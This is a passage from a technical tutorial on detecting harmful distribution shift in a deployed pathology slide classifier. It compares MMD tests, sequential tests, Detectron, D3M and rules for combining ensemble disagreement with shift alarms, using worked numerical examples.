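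Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that hold for every distribution and require no shuffling. For two samples of equal size m and a kernel that lies between 0 and 1, one such test raises an alarm if the squared MMD reaches (4/√m)·√(ln(1/α)), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With m = 220 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.47, which only a drastic change would reach. In their comparisons of brain recordings and gene activity, this test never detected a difference, whereas tests that set the threshold by resampling the pooled data missed at most 3.3 per cent of real differences. Other fast approximations require samples of equal size. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) reports that many users therefore choose resampling, although it takes more computation.

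### The width of the kernel

The kernel width is usually set to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Rabanser and colleagues used this rule in their tests on image collections. In the small example, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the rule would give a width of 1.5 instead of 1.

A width far below the median makes all the inputs look unrelated. Two inputs at the median distance from each other have a similarity of 0.61 when the width equals the median, but only 0.0003 when the width is a quarter of it. Every average in the estimate is then close to zero, and so is the difference between them. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, measured this effect on artificial data with 768 numbers per input and 500 inputs per sample, using an approximate version of the MMD. At widths of half the median or more, the test detected both a mild and a severe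 shift every time. At a quarter of the median, it detected the mild shift in 6.5 per cent of trials and the severe one in 51.5 per cent.

A very large width causes a different problem. The squared MMD is then approximately the squared difference between the two means, divided by σ², so the test detects only changes in the mean and would miss the faulty lamp. Yang's artificial shifts moved the mean, so they could not reveal this weakness. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* cites a finding that widths above the median all give the same power, the probability of detecting a real shift, but that can't hold for every kind of shift.

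An aggregated test uses several widths, for example five from a quarter of the median to four times the median, and raises an alarm if the result for any of them exceeds its threshold. Each threshold must be stricter than for a single test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. Because neighbouring widths give similar results, thresholds set by shuffling the data can be less strict than five unrelated tests would need. Ribero and colleagues also combine the results of different distance measures in this way. They consider the MMD suitable for smooth variations but warn that it may miss subtle or localised ones. No single test was best throughout their experiments.

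Engineers can also learn the kernel from data, as in the 2020 work by Liu and others that Ribero and colleagues cite. Typically, a neural network converts each input into a list of features, and a Gaussian kernel compares them. Training adjusts the network to make the MMD large relative to its random variation. The laboratory would have to train on one part of the window and test on the other, because a kernel tuned to a sample will pick up accidental differences in it. That leaves perhaps 110 of the 220 slides for the test. If the laboratory has kept slides from an earlier change of scanner, it could train the kernel on those and test on the full window, but the kernel might then be insensitive to other changes.

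### Raw images, features or outputs

The distance between two slides depends on how the laboratory represents them. Raw pixels work poorly because moving the tissue slightly on the glass changes thousands of pixels without changing anything that matters. The laboratory can instead use features that a neural network computes from the image, or the model's own outputs.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these options in 2019 on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photos. They simulated ten shifts, including noise at three strengths, rotation and similar image changes at three strengths, and the removal of images from one class. They set the share of affected images to 10, 50 or 100 per cent. For some of the methods, the table gives the share of shifts each one detected at the 5 per cent significance level.

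| Method | 50 recent images | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| MMD on 32 features from an untrained network | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| MMD on the classifier's outputs | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Separate tests on each of the classifier's outputs | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The untrained network compresses each image with random weights. It improved the MMD at every window size, which suggests that much of the gain came from having fewer numbers to compare. The last row applies a simpler test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to the classifier's ten outputs. It examines one output at a time and measures the largest gap between the cumulative frequencies of the two samples. This test did better than every version of the MMD. The result is several years old and comes from tiny images, so the ranking may not carry over to tissue slides or modern networks.

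In the cancer clinic example from the first section, the model flags about 20 slides in an ordinary window of 220, with a standard deviation of about four. Once the clinic sends its slides, the model flags about 56, so a test on the outputs would raise an alarm on the first day. Smaller changes in the class frequencies are much harder to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all images of one class out of ten, the tests on separate outputs detected the change in 7 per cent of cases with 200 images and in 70 per cent with 10,000.

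Outputs also discard information. If a new kind of tumour produces the same outputs as healthy tissue, a test on the outputs can't distinguish the two, although a test on the images might. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction of the data permits such cases but expect them to be rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. The gate should prevent missed tumours of this kind, so the laboratory has good reason to test both features and outputs.

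Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, likewise note that a two-sample test can give different results for different representations. They used the MMD and two other detectors to decide when to retrain malware classifiers. All three detectors achieved accuracy comparable to retraining at fixed intervals, with fewer retrainings. The MMD generally did worse than a detector that learns a boundary around normal data and tracks the number of samples outside it. In their setting, a false alarm only causes an unneeded retraining run, whereas in the laboratory it stops all clearances until the next test.

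### The length of the window

The smaller the shift, the more inputs a test needs to detect it. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in tumours and healthy tissue, with 12,600 measurements per sample. With only 25 samples from each group, the MMD test missed the difference in about 1 per cent of trials. A mild shift may go undetected even with thousands of inputs.

A rolling window of 1,100 slides covers a week in the laboratory. If a new scanner goes into service on Monday morning, its slides make up only a fifth of that window by Monday evening, but all of a 220-slide window. Results by Rabanser and colleagues for the MMD on features give a rough idea of how this affects detection. With 200 images, all from the shifted distribution, the test detected 60 per cent of shifts. With 1,000 images, it detected 44 per cent when a tenth of them had shifted, 60 per cent when half had, and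 78 per cent when all had.

The long window would therefore probably detect no more than the short one on Monday evening, but considerably more by Friday. The laboratory can run both tests at a level of 2.5 per cent each, which keeps the chance of a false alarm on any given day to at most 5 per cent. The short window detects large changes on the first day, and the long one detects some of the smaller ones by the end of the week, after the gate has cleared about 640 more slides.

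No window length guarantees detection of every shift. Gretton and colleagues prove this, and the following example adapts their construction to the laboratory. Suppose a software fault replaces the incoming slides with random picks from an archive of 48,400 old ones, the square of the window length of 220. In about 60 per cent of windows no image appears twice, and no test can distinguish such a window from 220 genuine slides. Any guaranteed detection rate therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of shift.

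### Computing cost

The estimator compares every input with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. With 1,320 slides in total, the laboratory needs about 870,000 similarities, which an ordinary computer can easily compute once and reuse for every shuffle. A reference sample of 100,000 inputs has about five billion pairs and needs a method that takes less computation. So does a robot that repeats the test every few seconds.

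Gretton and colleagues describe a version of the test that uses each input only once, so its computing time is proportional to the sample size. On three of four datasets, it reached a given detection rate with far less computing but needed much more data. This makes it a poor choice for a gate, which has to work with as few recent inputs as possible.

Random-feature approximations use all the data. They draw D random vectors w_i and offsets b_i, and convert each input x into a feature vector with D entries, √(2/D)·cos(w_i·x + b_i). The dot product of two feature vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel, so the squared distance between the two samples' mean feature vectors approximates the squared MMD. Yang compared this approximation with the exact calculation on the artificial data, using D = 500.

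| Shift | Exact squared MMD | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| Mild | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 0.264 |

The approximation is too high when there is no shift. The permutation test still works because the shuffled values are also too high. Both methods led to the same three decisions, and a test with 200 shuffles took about half a second. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses the Nyström approximation instead, which represents the data through a small number of landmark points.

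Other tests avoid the shuffles. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) proposes a test that is hundreds of times faster than the standard one but loses about a factor of √2 in power. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, divide the training, reference and recent data into small batches. They compute the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a recent batch, then use a standard t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average. This suits companies with huge volumes of data, but with 220 slides the batches would be tiny.

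### Testing every day

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and the laboratory runs one every working day. Thirty tests produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Each false alarm gives the pathologists about 160 extra readings.

The daily tests are not quite independent if they all use the same reference sample. The average is still 1.5 false alarms a month, but the alarms tend to cluster. For instance, a reference week with unusually many skin samples may cause several false alarms in one month, while a more typical week may cause none.

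The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 30 tests, the laboratory would raise an alarm only if the p-value were at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The chance of any false alarm in the whole period is then at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold makes each test less likely to detect a real shift. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so the corrected test needs at least 599 shuffles and could never raise an alarm with only 100.

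The correction also requires the laboratory to fix the number of tests in advance, but a gate may run for years. A sequential test controls the false-alarm probability however long it runs, so the laboratory can check the result after every window and stop at any time. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no shift.

The laboratory starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it each day by 1/(2√p), where p is the day's p-value. If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1 or slightly less, so the capital isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. If the laboratory raises an alarm at 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long it continues testing.

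Suppose the p-value is 0.05 on four consecutive days. The capital grows by a factor of 2.24 each day and reaches 25 on the fourth. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, none of the four p-values would raise an alarm. The sequential test accumulates weak evidence that persists across days, which is typical of a new scanner or a new source of slides.

Its weakness is that the capital shrinks during uneventful periods. After 30 uneventful days it is typically around 0.003, and the same run of p-values would then need eleven days to raise it to 20. The laboratory could reset the capital to 1 every month, but each reset would add a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

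The guarantee also requires each p-value to be valid regardless of the earlier ones. Sharing a reference sample between tests violates this requirement, so the laboratory would need new reference slides for every test, which comes to 6,600 slides over 30 days at 220 a day. Correlation between successive inputs is another problem, and it is why Rabanser and colleagues left open the question of how to detect shifts in continuous data. A robot's camera frames are an extreme case because each is nearly identical to the one before.

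### A shift in one feature

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with several detectors, including the MMD test with default settings. The data were census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. To test detection, Singh gradually raised the age values over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The table shows, for three of the detectors, the share of those ten days on which each raised an alarm.

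| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Population stability index | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| MMD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The MMD test never detected the change, partly because it compares all the features at once. If 14 independent features each have a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two records is 28. Shifting one feature by one standard deviation raises the average squared distance between old and new records only to 29. For that feature alone, the average would rise from 2 to 3.

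The scale of the features may have made this worse. The census data include a survey weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh's list of preprocessing steps does not include rescaling. A difference of 20 years hardly affects the distance between two records when another feature is that large. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the default settings than against the MMD itself. It also comes from one tabular dataset, and a shift in a single column has no close equivalent in images, where a new scanner changes almost every pixel.

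Singh's experiment provides only weak evidence that the MMD test raises few false alarms. The test raised between 0 and 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, depending on the number of records per day, whereas a valid test at the 5 per cent level should raise about 1.5. The figure was probably low because the experiment drew its "no shift" records from the reference data themselves. Real new data contain new people, so they would match the reference sample less closely. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the numbers in the study's tables are identical with and without it. The experiment therefore can't show how much the correction helps or what drawbacks it has.

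Singh's finding about another detector, the population stability index, is more convincing. The index divides a feature's values into bins and compares how many fall into each, and Singh used the common alarm threshold of 0.2 for every sample size. With 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, compared with 1.6 days at 200 records and none at 300. Small samples differ more by chance, so a fixed threshold can't suit every sample size. The permutation test adapts to the sample size automatically, which is a good reason to prefer it.

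For tabular data, it makes sense to run separate tests on individual features alongside the MMD, as Yang's monitoring system does. In a trial with 20 features, five of which had shifted, the separate tests identified all five once the shift reached a fairly small size. The MMD has an advantage when the change is only in the relation between features, such as two measurements that stop rising together, because the separate tests can't detect it.

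### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

A small p-value means that the inputs have probably changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photos from the opposite side. The shift test clearly distinguished the two sets, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also compared the training and test images of the MNIST digit collection, which supposedly come from the same distribution. The test detected a shift because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which was also harmless.

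Such alarms become more frequent as the window grows, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference detectable. The size of the MMD is also an unreliable guide to whether a shift will cause errors. If the scanner's software begins to print a date in the corner of every image, the pixels change on every slide, but the model may ignore the date. The slides from the cancer clinic look ordinary individually, yet they more than triple the error rate among the proposed clearances.

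The MMD cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the new guideline on borderline growths, with any kernel or window. Tan and colleagues state the general rule that, without labels, one can detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers only if the inputs change too.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling a few inputs. They train a second classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs, then have someone label the recent inputs it identifies most confidently. If the original model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 inputs. The method is less promising for the cancer clinic because its slides do not look unusual, so the second classifier has no good way to pick out the errors. Also, at an error rate of 3.6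 per cent, 20 proposed clearances contain fewer than one error on average.

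## Testing whether a shift harms the model

Since the MMD test also detects harmless changes, the laboratory needs a way to identify the harmful ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, points out that the total variation distance is unsigned. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs. The MMD is also unsigned. If the laboratory lost the clinic where the model has its highest error rate, the overall error rate would fall, but the MMD could rise as much as it would if a new clinic with many tumours joined.

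*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the running average of the model's error exceeds R₀ + ε at some point, where R₀ is the average error under normal conditions and ε is a tolerance. In the laboratory, 1 per cent of the proposed clearances are normally wrong, so a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points sets the threshold at 1.5 per cent. A date stamp that the model ignores is harmless, but the cancer clinic's slides, with an error rate of 3.6 per cent, are harmful once they push the average above that threshold.

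Without labels, a test needs a substitute for that average. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing the shift on older data with known labels. For example, the laboratory could recolour labelled slides to match a new scanner and count the model's errors on them. The method requires knowing what changed, because a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift. The tests below don't require knowing the cause, and most rely on disagreement between models.

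### Disagreement over a whole window

The ensemble already gives each slide a disagreement score, so the laboratory can compare the scores in the latest window with those on normal slides. This test can detect only changes that affect the networks' outputs. If the date stamp doesn't affect any network's output, the scores stay the same and the test raises no alarm.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried two simple versions. One counts the inputs on which the ensemble members disagree on the class. The other computes the entropy of the members' averaged prediction for each input and compares the two sets of entropies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

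One of their datasets, Camelyon17, resembles the running example. It contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumours. A model trained on images from three hospitals was 93 per cent accurate there and 81 per cent accurate at another hospital, whose images have visibly higher contrast. The first version raised an alarm for only 13 per cent of 50-image windows from the new hospital. The ensemble members mostly agreed with one another, even though they were wrong much more often than at the original three.

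### Detectron

In their test, Detectron, Ginsberg and colleagues train classifiers to contradict the deployed model on the window while doing equally well on the training data. If this succeeds, the training data do not determine the right answers for the window, and there is no good reason to trust the deployed model there.

A test of this kind should tolerate changes that the model has learned to handle. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees, including angles missing from the training data. A rotation of 30 degrees is therefore a shift that does not harm this network.

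For the laboratory's two classes, the test works as follows.

1. Copy the deployed model and continue training it on two sets of slides: the training slides with their correct labels, and the window with the opposite of the deployed model's answers.
2. Give each of the N slides in the window a weight of 1/(N + 1), compared with 1 for a training slide. With 220 slides, reversing every answer in the window then counts for 220/221, which is less than getting one more training slide right.
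3. Stop after a few passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy on separate normal slides falls by more than 5 per cent.
4. Remove the slides on which the new classifier disagrees with the deployed model, and train another classifier on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no slides remain.
5. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the window that step 4 removed.

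With more than two classes, there is no single opposite label. So if the deployed model chose class f(x) out of K classes, the new classifier minimises −[1/(K − 1)] Σ log p(c), where the sum runs over all classes c other than f(x). This quantity is lowest when the classifier gives f(x) zero probability and all other classes equal probability.

A disagreement rate means little by itself, because a large network can learn to disagree on almost anything. In an experiment by Ginsberg and colleagues, the rate eventually approached 100 per cent on both normal and shifted images, but it rose faster on the shifted ones. So they run the procedure 100 times on normal samples the same size as the window and take the 95th percentile of the rates as the threshold. If 95 of 100 normal windows gave at most 40 disagreements and today's window gave 70, the test would raise an alarm.

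The disagreements also indicate which inputs the model may misclassify. As more classifiers joined the ensemble, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the images that none of them disputed, which suggests that the disputed images included many of its errors.

Detectron needs the training data for every test, which may be a problem with patient records. It also has to train new classifiers each time. Training five classifiers on small photos took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a daily test but not for a robot that has to decide within seconds.

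A more fundamental concern is that the test may flag harmless shifts. If the slides in the window carry the date stamp, a classifier that trains on them could learn to reverse its answer whenever it sees a date. The original training slides have no dates, so its accuracy on them would not suffer, and the disagreement rate would be high even though the deployed model ignores the date. Ginsberg and colleagues try to preserve what the deployed model has learned by using the same training method and data augmentation, but they accept that a more flexible family of models will count more shifts as harmful. Their main theorem proves that enough extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs, but not that the model has become less accurate.

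### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a test that needs neither the training data nor any training once the model is in use. It replaces the search for a disagreeing classifier with random sampling.

The model has a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. Averaging over these distributions gives the model's answer. To calibrate the test, engineers draw a window-sized sample of unshifted data that they kept out of training. For each input, they draw a random score for every class, turn the scores into probabilities and draw a label from those. They repeat this 5,000 times, each time recording the share of inputs whose random label differs from the model's answer. The largest share is the maximum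 disagreement rate.

Repeating the calibration on 1,000 normal samples gives the normal range of this rate. In use, the monitor computes the rate for the current window in the same way and raises an alarm if that rate reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the normal values, where α is again the permitted false-alarm rate.

Suppose the model gives every slide a 2 per cent probability of belonging to the class it did not choose. A set of random labels drawn from these probabilities for 220 slides differs from the model's answers on 4.4 slides on average, and the largest difference among 5,000 sets is about 14 slides. If a shift raises this probability to 4 per cent, the largest difference rises to about 21, well above the normal range.

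D3M draws scores independently for each input, so the spread of the last layer affects the result only through the averaged probabilities, unless engineers rescale the scores with a setting called the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled them only for Camelyon17. In their other experiments, D3M therefore measured the model's average lack of confidence over the window rather than disagreement between competing explanations of the data. That average can still be a good warning sign, but confident wrong answers add almost nothing to it.

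### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M. This version searches all models in the family that have low error on normal data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model on the window. The proofs assume two classes, independent inputs and no concept shift.

Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate for harmless shifts is at most α plus a term proportional to exp(d − nε₀²), where n is the number of labelled training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin on the error, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is. The extra term is tiny when the model family is simple and n is large. A large neural network can have a d far greater than n, and the bound is then uninformative because it exceeds 100 per cent.

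The proofs also define harm by disagreement instead of error. A shift counts as deteriorating if some model with low error on normal data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the normal data. A real rise in error always meets this definition if the family of models contains the true labelling rule, because that rule will disagree with the deployed model more often. A shift that meets the definition may not raise the deployed model's error, however, since the other model may be the one that is wrong.

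Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma stating that the two definitions agree if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the model's error on normal data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But the lemma's own proof uses the fact that the rise in disagreement can never exceed κ, so no real shift satisfies the condition. Even in the idealised case, then, a D3M alarm is evidence of harm but doesn't prove it.

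### Detection with 10 to 50 inputs

Both papers measured how often the tests detect three shifts known to be harmful. Besides Camelyon17, they used CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photos collected to resemble CIFAR-10. A model that was 87 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 was only 77 per cent accurate on these photos. The third dataset contains heart-disease records, with training data from Cleveland and Hungary and shifted data from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the percentage of shifted windows that raised an alarm, for windows of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

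| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 20 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
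| D3M | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 | 38 / 25 / 69 |

The comparison slightly favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues report a significance level of 0.10 for all their experiments, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate on deteriorated data, which the laboratory would not have before a shift occurs. They left out the strongest test overall, the entropy version of Detectron, which uses the same specially trained classifiers but compares the entropy of their averaged predictions.

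How well the gate's two signals performed depended on the kind of shift. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensemble's entropy detected the shift much better than the MMD did. The new photos look like the old ones, so comparing images reveals little, but they are harder for the networks to classify. The MMD detected the shift 24 per cent of the time with ten photos, but no more often than the permitted false-alarm rate with 50. This is odd, because more data should help, and may reflect unstable training of the kernel. On Camelyon17, where the images differ visibly, the MMD did better with 10 or 20 inputs, but the ensemble did better with 50.

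Detectron beat both signals on Camelyon17 by a wide margin, detecting 97 per cent of shifts with ten images. This supports training classifiers to disagree instead of relying on disagreement between ordinary ensemble members. But every shift in the table is harmful, so the results measure sensitivity and do not show whether a test ignores harmless shifts. A test that raised an alarm at any visible change would have done just as well.

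D3M's average detection rates also hide large differences between runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained and calibrated it ten times for each entry, counting only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent on normal data. For heart disease, the standard deviation between runs was 19 percentage points with windows of 10 inputs, 28 with 20 and 33 with 50. With 20 inputs, the standard deviation exceeded the average detection rate of 25 per cent, so some monitors must have missed nearly all the shifted windows. A laboratory could check its monitor's false-alarm rate on normal slides, but it would need examples of the shift to measure the detection rate. With windows of 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99 per cent of shifts on all three datasets, and the standard deviation was at most one percentage point.

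### Hospital records with and without harm

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues included a shift that does little or no harm. They used the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days, and tested windows of 200 patients with α = 0.05. First they trained a model on records from before 2018 and applied it to the records from each half-year up to the end of 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

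Then they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8 per cent died within 14 days, compared with 0.8 per cent of the younger group. The model's performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew. All the methods raised alarms, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the others.

The result for drift over time is more informative, because tests for any change in the inputs can also detect a switch to very old patients. D3M raised few alarms when the model still worked, as the gate requires. However, the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and it does not show how D3M would respond to a large but harmless change, such as a new scanner whose colours the model handles well.

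### A sequential test without labels

The tests described so far need a window of fixed length, which engineers have to choose without knowing how large the shift will be. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sequential test, which can run after every input. It extends a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that requires the correct answer for every case. That method computes a lower limit on the running average of the error and raises an alarm if this limit exceeds the normal error by more than a tolerance. With a stated probability, the limit is valid at all times at once.

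Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input, so they don't need labels once the first model is in use. They argue that predicting the error is often easier than making the first model correct, because a model that works well overall may fail on particular subgroups, and the second model only has to recognise those.

Even so, their error predictors were poor, typically explaining less than 30 per cent of the variation in the error. The test therefore uses only whether the predicted error exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold on labelled data to include as many high-error cases as possible above it, while allowing at most 20 per cent of the cases above it to have a low true error.

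Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 labelled clearances, of which 100 are wrong. The second model marks 80 as risky, and 64 of those are wrong. When the cancer clinic's slides arrive, the error rate rises to 3.6 per cent. If the second model still marks 64 per cent of the errors, it will mark about 2.5 per cent of all clearances, up from 0.8 per cent. Normally, 0.16 per cent of all clearances are correct but marked as risky. If that share has not grown, at least 2.3 per cent of the clearances must be wrong, which is more than the normal 1 per cent.

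The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases the second model marks despite a low error make up no larger a share, on average since monitoring began, than they did in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption would fail if a new scanner led the second model to predict high errors on slides that the first model handled well. The test can also miss harm, because the second model may predict a low error for a new kind of tumour that does not resemble any past error.

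The test also has to allow for sampling error, which is a serious problem when errors are rare. Amoukou and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the labelled data, which gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence. The test subtracts this margin from the estimate of the current error rate and adds it to the normal one. The adjusted current rate would be at most 1.1 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for the normal rate, so the test would never raise an alarm about the cancer clinic. Their more sensitive version compares only the errors that the second model detects, but its limit would still be 1.9 per cent. With 100,000 labelled clearances, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points and an alarm becomes possible. An interval designed for rare events would also help.

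The reported experiments had more frequent errors or larger changes. In one, Amoukou and colleagues simulated 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets. When they gave their test the true errors, it classed 2,971 of these shifts as harmful. With predicted errors, it detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts on average, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. When they put the predicted errors directly into the older method, it detected 67 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

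The researchers also trained one model per state on US census records from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. This time the new test detected only 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, after about 430 records on average, but 1.9 per cent of its alarms were false. The older method with predicted errors detected 1 per cent of the harmful shifts. An alarm from the new test was therefore strong evidence of harm in this experiment, but the test missed so many harmful shifts that the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence of safety.

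The test is also slow to react because it averages over the whole period since monitoring began. If the laboratory's model has worked normally for a year, a few weeks of bad results will hardly change the average. Restarting the test regularly would make it react faster but add false alarms, as with the sequential MMD test.

### When disagreement cannot reveal harm

Like the gate's other signals, these tests cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as the new guideline on borderline growths.

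A test also fails if the model family contains no suitable alternative. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the true boundary between two classes is curved but the family contains only straight lines. The lines that fit the training data all give the same answers on the shifted data, so Detectron finds no disagreement, even if those answers are wrong. The researchers consider this case unlikely because such a simple model would usually do badly on normal data too, and nobody would deploy it.

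The third kind of failure can occur even with a suitable family and unlimited data. Suppose two rare types of slide, A and B, each make up 2 per cent of normal slides, and good models differ only on these. The deployed model gets every A slide wrong and every B slide right. An alternative model that gets every A slide right and every B slide wrong has the same error rate of 2 per cent, so the two disagree on 4 per cent of normal slides. If type B then disappears and type A grows to 3 per cent, the deployed model's error rises from 2 to 3 per cent, but the maximum disagreement falls from 4 to 3 per cent.

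Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the maximum disagreement on the new data is no higher than on normal data, even the idealised D3M detects a harmful shift at a rate only on the order of α, however many inputs it sees. Raising α would catch more of these shifts but cause more false alarms. Their remedy is a more accurate model. If the deployed model and all the permitted alternatives got both types right on normal data, the normal disagreement would be close to zero, and any disagreement on new slides would stand out.

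## Rules for combining the two signals

In its third step, the gate combines the ensemble's disagreement on a slide with the latest result of the window test, which may be the MMD test or one of the tests for harm. Using both signals makes sense because neither kind was best at detecting every harmful shift, but how well they work together depends heavily on the rule that combines them. In a robot experiment described below, a poor rule did worse than leaving the robot's controller alone.

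### The four cases

| Disagreement on the slide | Shift alarm | Likely situation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Off | An ordinary slide in an ordinary week | Clear the slide |
| High | Off | A rare tumour or crushed tissue among ordinary slides | Send this slide to a pathologist |
| Low | On | The inputs have changed, but the ensemble members still agree | Send more slides to pathologists and find out whether the change is harmful |
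| High | On | The training data do not cover the new conditions, such as a new scanner's colours | Defer the slide and look for the cause |

Low disagreement during an alarm is the hardest case to interpret. It could result from the date stamp that the model ignores, from the cancer clinic's slides, or from a new scanner that removes the bluish tint by which all the members recognise tumours. Clearing slides as before is dangerous unless the date stamp is the cause. To tell these causes apart, the laboratory needs more information, such as a pathologist's reading of some of the cleared slides.

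If ensemble disagreement on a slide is high but the shift test raises no alarm, one extra reading of that slide is enough, since nothing suggests that the day's other slides have the same problem.

### Either signal or both

Let d be the disagreement on a slide and τ its threshold. The two simplest rules are:

- **Either:** defer if d > τ or the shift alarm is on.
- **Both:** defer only if d > τ and the shift alarm is on.

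Doctors face the same choice when they combine two diagnostic tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call the rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative" in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

Suppose that in normal weeks the disagreement exceeds its threshold on 5 per cent of proposed clearances, and the shift test raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of windows. If the signals are independent, the "either" rule defers 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95 per cent of normal cases, and the "both" rule defers 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 per cent. Suppose also that after a harmful shift the disagreement flags 60 per cent of the wrong clearances, and the shift alarm is on for 80 per cent of them. The "either" rule then misses 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of the errors, while the "both" rule misses 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 per cent, more than either signal would miss alone.

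The figure of 5.95 per cent is an average over very uneven days. On most days the "either" rule defers about 10 of the 200 proposed clearances. On one working day in a hundred, a false alarm adds the other 190, and the pathologists need to be able to handle all 200. The "both" rule avoids such days almost entirely, which could suit a system where every deferral is very expensive. But it is hard to justify for a gate meant to prevent missed tumours, because in an ordinary week it never defers a rare tumour, however much the members disagree.

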